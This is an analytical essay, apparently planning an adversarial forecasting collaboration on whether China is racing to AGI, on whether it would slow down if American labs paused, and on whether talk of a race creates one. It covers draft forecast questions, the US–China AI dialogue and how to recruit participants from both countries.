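A plan addressed to ministries and provinces is harder to fake than a speech, because officials act on it. If Beijing wanted officials to concentrate on AGI, a misleading AI+ Initiative would lead them to put money and staff into the wrong projects. Beijing could correct this with a secret instruction, but a leak would become more likely as more people received it. Budgets and internal instructions should therefore usually be given more weight than speeches.

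The two sides should write down their ratios before the next evidence arrives. For example, each year before the government's work report appears, each participant could give ratios for several possible contents, such as a named AGI programme, a large new computing budget or another year of AI+.

### Whether both states are racing

The argument about racing contains three claims, and people who accept one may reject the others. The simplest is that the United States and China are both racing. The US government plainly says that it is, and Werbach points out that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan is subtitled "Winning the Race". For China, supporters of the claim rely on much the same evidence as for the frontier hypothesis.

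Critics doubt that the United States and China are pursuing the same goal. Chan thinks China is in several races at once, for efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI. In an interview published by the Harvard Kennedy School, a researcher describes "multiple wars at once", in which diffusion matters more than AGI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the premise that makes a race to AGI so urgent, which is that whoever gets there first will gain a lasting and perhaps permanent advantage.

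The American goal is not clear either. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". His colleague David Sacks said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Two governments competing for customers are in a kind of race, but neither would necessarily win it by slowing the other's most advanced research.

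Participants therefore have to specify what the countries are racing to achieve. They should also say whether "racing" means only that both countries want to lead, or that each speeds up because the other does. A country could badly want to lead in AI without paying much attention to how fast its rival is moving.

### Whether China would slow down if American firms did

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow frontier development. He also asked the US government to stop sales of powerful chips to China. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that America could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China. Amodei said the "toughest dilemma" of his proposal was that China might not slow down.

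Much of the Chinese commentary seems to support Johnson. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace.

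But these people were rejecting a particular proposal. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The same China Daily article called for the United States and China to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals.

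Chinese commentators might mean all this, or they might say it to sound reasonable while refusing to slow down on any terms. Readers can't tell which from the commentary, because nobody has offered China a slowdown without new chip restrictions.

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe the US-China AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears falling further behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing regardless of what the other does, so China would not slow down even if it were sure that American firms had.

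Beijing may see the choice differently. Suppose it assigns a value of 4 to both sides slowing, 3 to carrying on while the Americans slow, 2 to both sides carrying on, and 0 to slowing alone. If p is the chance that the Americans slow, then slowing is worth 4p to Beijing, and carrying on is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Beijing does better by slowing only if p is above two-thirds.

A government with these invented preferences would refuse a slowdown today if it distrusted American promises, but could agree to one it was able to verify. Such distrust does exist. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that American firms "all want others to slow down while they keep running". So the important disagreement may be about what China would do if it could verify that American firms were slowing down too.

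China might also slow down without choosing to. Some of its developers are said to rely on distilling American models, so a pause in American releases would leave them with less to copy. The organiser should ask separately whether Chinese developers would decide to slow down and whether their models would improve more slowly.

### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, about how American companies promoted the idea of a race with China. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his organisation would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that a safety bill in California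 would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response, including in every policy proposal.

This is good evidence that companies spread the idea and expected to gain from it. It doesn't show that they were wrong, since people can profit from a true warning. It also doesn't show whether their talk changed what either government did.

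Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the story of a race could be self-fulfilling. The most direct evidence in the article comes from a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, who said that the first line of the Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If many others had the same experience, American talk of a race would be weakening the people most likely to favour caution, but so far this is one person's account.

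Some evidence also counts against the claim. American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, after Beijing published its goal for 2030, so at first Chinese plans influenced American talk. Supporters of opposite policies have also used that talk. Anthropic used it to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia and Sacks argued that America would win by selling more of its technology.

The effects of talking about a race are also hard to separate from the effects of policy. Chan traces Beijing's urgency about chips to American export controls, and Chinese leaders might have reacted the same way if Washington had introduced the controls without mentioning a race.

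### A question for each claim

These drafts are rough, but each has an answer that both sides could recognise.

| Claim | Question | Data source | Date | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states are racing | By 31 December 2028, will the American and Chinese governments each have assigned computing power equal to 100,000 Nvidia H200s to a single programme to build AGI? | Budgets, procurement records and satellite images | 31 March 2029 | Three specialists: each side names one, and those two choose the third |
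| China would not slow | If OpenAI and Anthropic both announce, by the end of 2027, a pause of at least 90 days in training their most capable models, will Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI announce one of at least 30 days within six months? | Company and government announcements | 30 June 2028 | The same three specialists |
| Talk helps to create a race | Will Chinese AI specialists who read the opening of the American AI Action Plan support safety testing less, by at least 10 points out of 100, than those who read a version without the race language? | A survey that assigns the two versions at random | 31 December 2027 | The arbiter, who runs the survey |

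Participants should answer the question about both states separately for each government, because one might assign the computing power and the other might not. Because the question covers only states, the answer would be "no" if the American government left the work to companies, even if those companies were competing as hard as they could.

The question about slowing needs two versions. In one, participants assume that the American pause comes with an offer of mutual inspection and no new chip restrictions. In the other, it comes with new chip restrictions and no offer of inspection. Someone who believes that China would never slow should give nearly the same low probability both times, while someone who thinks the problem is distrust should give a much higher probability in the first version. If the American pause never happens, the organiser can't score the forecasts but can still learn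 from the difference between the two answers.

Participants should also state what they assume caused the American pause, since a frightening accident could lead Chinese developers to pause as well.

The claim about talk is the only one of the three that an organiser can test with an experiment. If answers vary by about 25 points from person to person, which is a guess, detecting a 10-point difference takes around 100 people in each group. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 400 in each group, probably more specialists than would agree to take part. The organiser could also run the reverse experiment in the United States, using Chen's remark instead of the Action Plan.

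A survey like this measures opinions just after people have read a few lines. Years of speeches might have a larger effect, or a smaller one if people get used to them. Specialists' opinions are also only indirectly connected to government policy. A positive result would show that one step in the argument is sound, and a clear negative result would weaken the argument.

### What the pauses and the dialogue could reveal

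American companies say they have already slowed a little. Kanchwala reports that Amodei and Altman both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and that Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Both men have an interest in being believed, so an arbiter would need confidential records of training runs to establish how long each company slowed and what it stopped.

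An organiser would learn very little about Beijing's aims if Chinese developers carried on. The government would have reason to continue whether it was racing to catch up on AGI or was interested in diffusion and still wanted useful products. Acceleration would be better evidence. If Beijing pooled chips or released emergency funding while American firms were holding back, the frontier hypothesis would become more likely.

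The capability lag could easily mislead here. If American developers made no progress for two months while Chinese developers worked at their usual pace, the lag could shrink by up to two months without any change of plan in China.

The US–China dialogue on AI is at an early stage. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). By early December, Kanchwala described the status of the talks and the channel as unclear. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the November summit in Shenzhen.

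At that summit, Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Until a written statement includes it, an organiser should record it as one side's account.

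Meetings and general statements don't distinguish well between the hypotheses. Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while they were competing to build them, and two governments racing towards AGI would also want to avoid an accidental war.

The incident channel could be more revealing, because a government that promptly reports its own failures gives its rival useful information and admits to a weakness. One test is whether, by the end of 2027, either government has told the other about a serious incident in one of its own systems before the news became public. Several such reports from Beijing would be only modest evidence against a secret race, because Beijing could report minor incidents and hide the important ones.

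Outsiders may never see the messages, so the arbiter could ask both governments only for the number of reports. The count will be meaningless until the governments agree on what to report. Gong suggested that they start by aligning their definitions of an AI accident.

### Recruiting people from both countries

A project about Beijing's aims needs Chinese participants, but they may not be free to say what they think. Someone at a state university could take a serious risk by forecasting that the leadership is racing in secret, or that it would break a promise to slow down. The organiser can ask participants about published budgets and chip deliveries instead of leaders' motives, and let them forecast under pseudonyms, with only the arbiter knowing who they are. They should also be able to withdraw an answer before publication.

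When participants are anonymous, readers can't check who they are or what they have at stake. If every Chinese participant gives the official view, their agreement is weak evidence.

Press quotations poorly represent the range of Chinese opinion. Stan reports that the three researchers the Global Times gathered to criticise Amodei's essay made much the same argument as one another. The speakers in Hong Kong differed more. Gao stressed development, while Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed its limits.

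Americans who take part can also face criticism. Transformer reported that when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The organiser should agree with each participant on how to describe their role in public.

The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, used it in a 2023 statement about AI development. ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that a later article in the party newspaper explained the term as AI that can do multiple tasks. Someone who read only the English translation could easily have read the statement as a declaration that China was racing to build AGI.

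Americans have created a similar problem. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, shows that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The organiser should write each question in both languages and define AGI by what it can do. A second translator should then translate the Chinese version back into English so both sides can compare it with the original.

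Some American participants will have seen classified intelligence about China. They can't explain what they know, so their opponents can't challenge it. Chinese participants may be equally unable to discuss unpublished figures on computing power. The project should therefore use only public evidence and ask participants to say whether they have had access to relevant secrets.

Commercial interests are common on every side. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a widely read essay in 2024 urging America to beat China to AGI, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. A Chinese adviser to a chip maker would have a similar conflict of interest. Excluding everyone with an interest would remove many of the best-informed people, but no side should consist only of people who would make money if it won.

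It is harder to notice when the experts all come from one network. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the 2023 study of AI risk and two research organisations, CSET and RAND, that Transformer links to the Biden administration's thinking on chips. As the article discloses, Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, and it supports the centre where the article's author works.

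The same foundation has funded people who shaped the policy of containing China and people who criticise the idea behind it, so its money doesn't make everyone agree. But people who attend the same meetings and read the same essays may share assumptions that neither side thinks to question, such as the importance of AGI. The organiser should ask participants who funds them and recruit at least one person on each side from outside the network.

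The same expert can also appear in several sources. Chan gave the testimony to Congress, spoke in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* and was quoted in Transformer's article. A reader could count these as three sources for the diffusion hypothesis when they are all one person's judgment.

The two camps may also have different expertise. The panellists in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* broadly agreed that China does not treat AI as a race centred on AGI, and many China specialists hold similar views. Some of the best-known supporters of the frontier hypothesis come from AI companies and know more about the technology than about Chinese politics. Each side needs knowledge of both China and AI, because if the organiser recruits only the best-known names, neither side will be able to judge the other's evidence.

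### What has been tried

Nobody appears to have published an adversarial collaboration or a commissioned counter-report on Beijing's aims or on any of the three racing claims. The closest is ChinaTalk's essay, which uses evidence from early 2025 in a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic on whether China is racing to AGI, but one anonymous author wrote both parts. The author found the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, and named signs that would change this verdict.

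The essay is a useful list of arguments, but it gives no probabilities, and because one author wrote both sides, no opponent could raise an unexpected argument. An organiser could get more out of it by asking a real believer and a real skeptic to correct the arguments written for their side, and then collecting a likelihood ratio for every piece of evidence.

Chinese and American experts already meet in other settings. Werbach mentions the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from the two countries discuss extreme risks, and a workshop he helped to organise at Peking University in 2025. Participants in these meetings look for common ground but don't commit to a test.

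Unofficial talks between the two countries would still be a good place to find participants, but a reader of ChinaTalk's essay commented that he had met more skeptics than believers at them. People who think Beijing is secretly racing may see little point in attending, so the organiser will have to look for them elsewhere.
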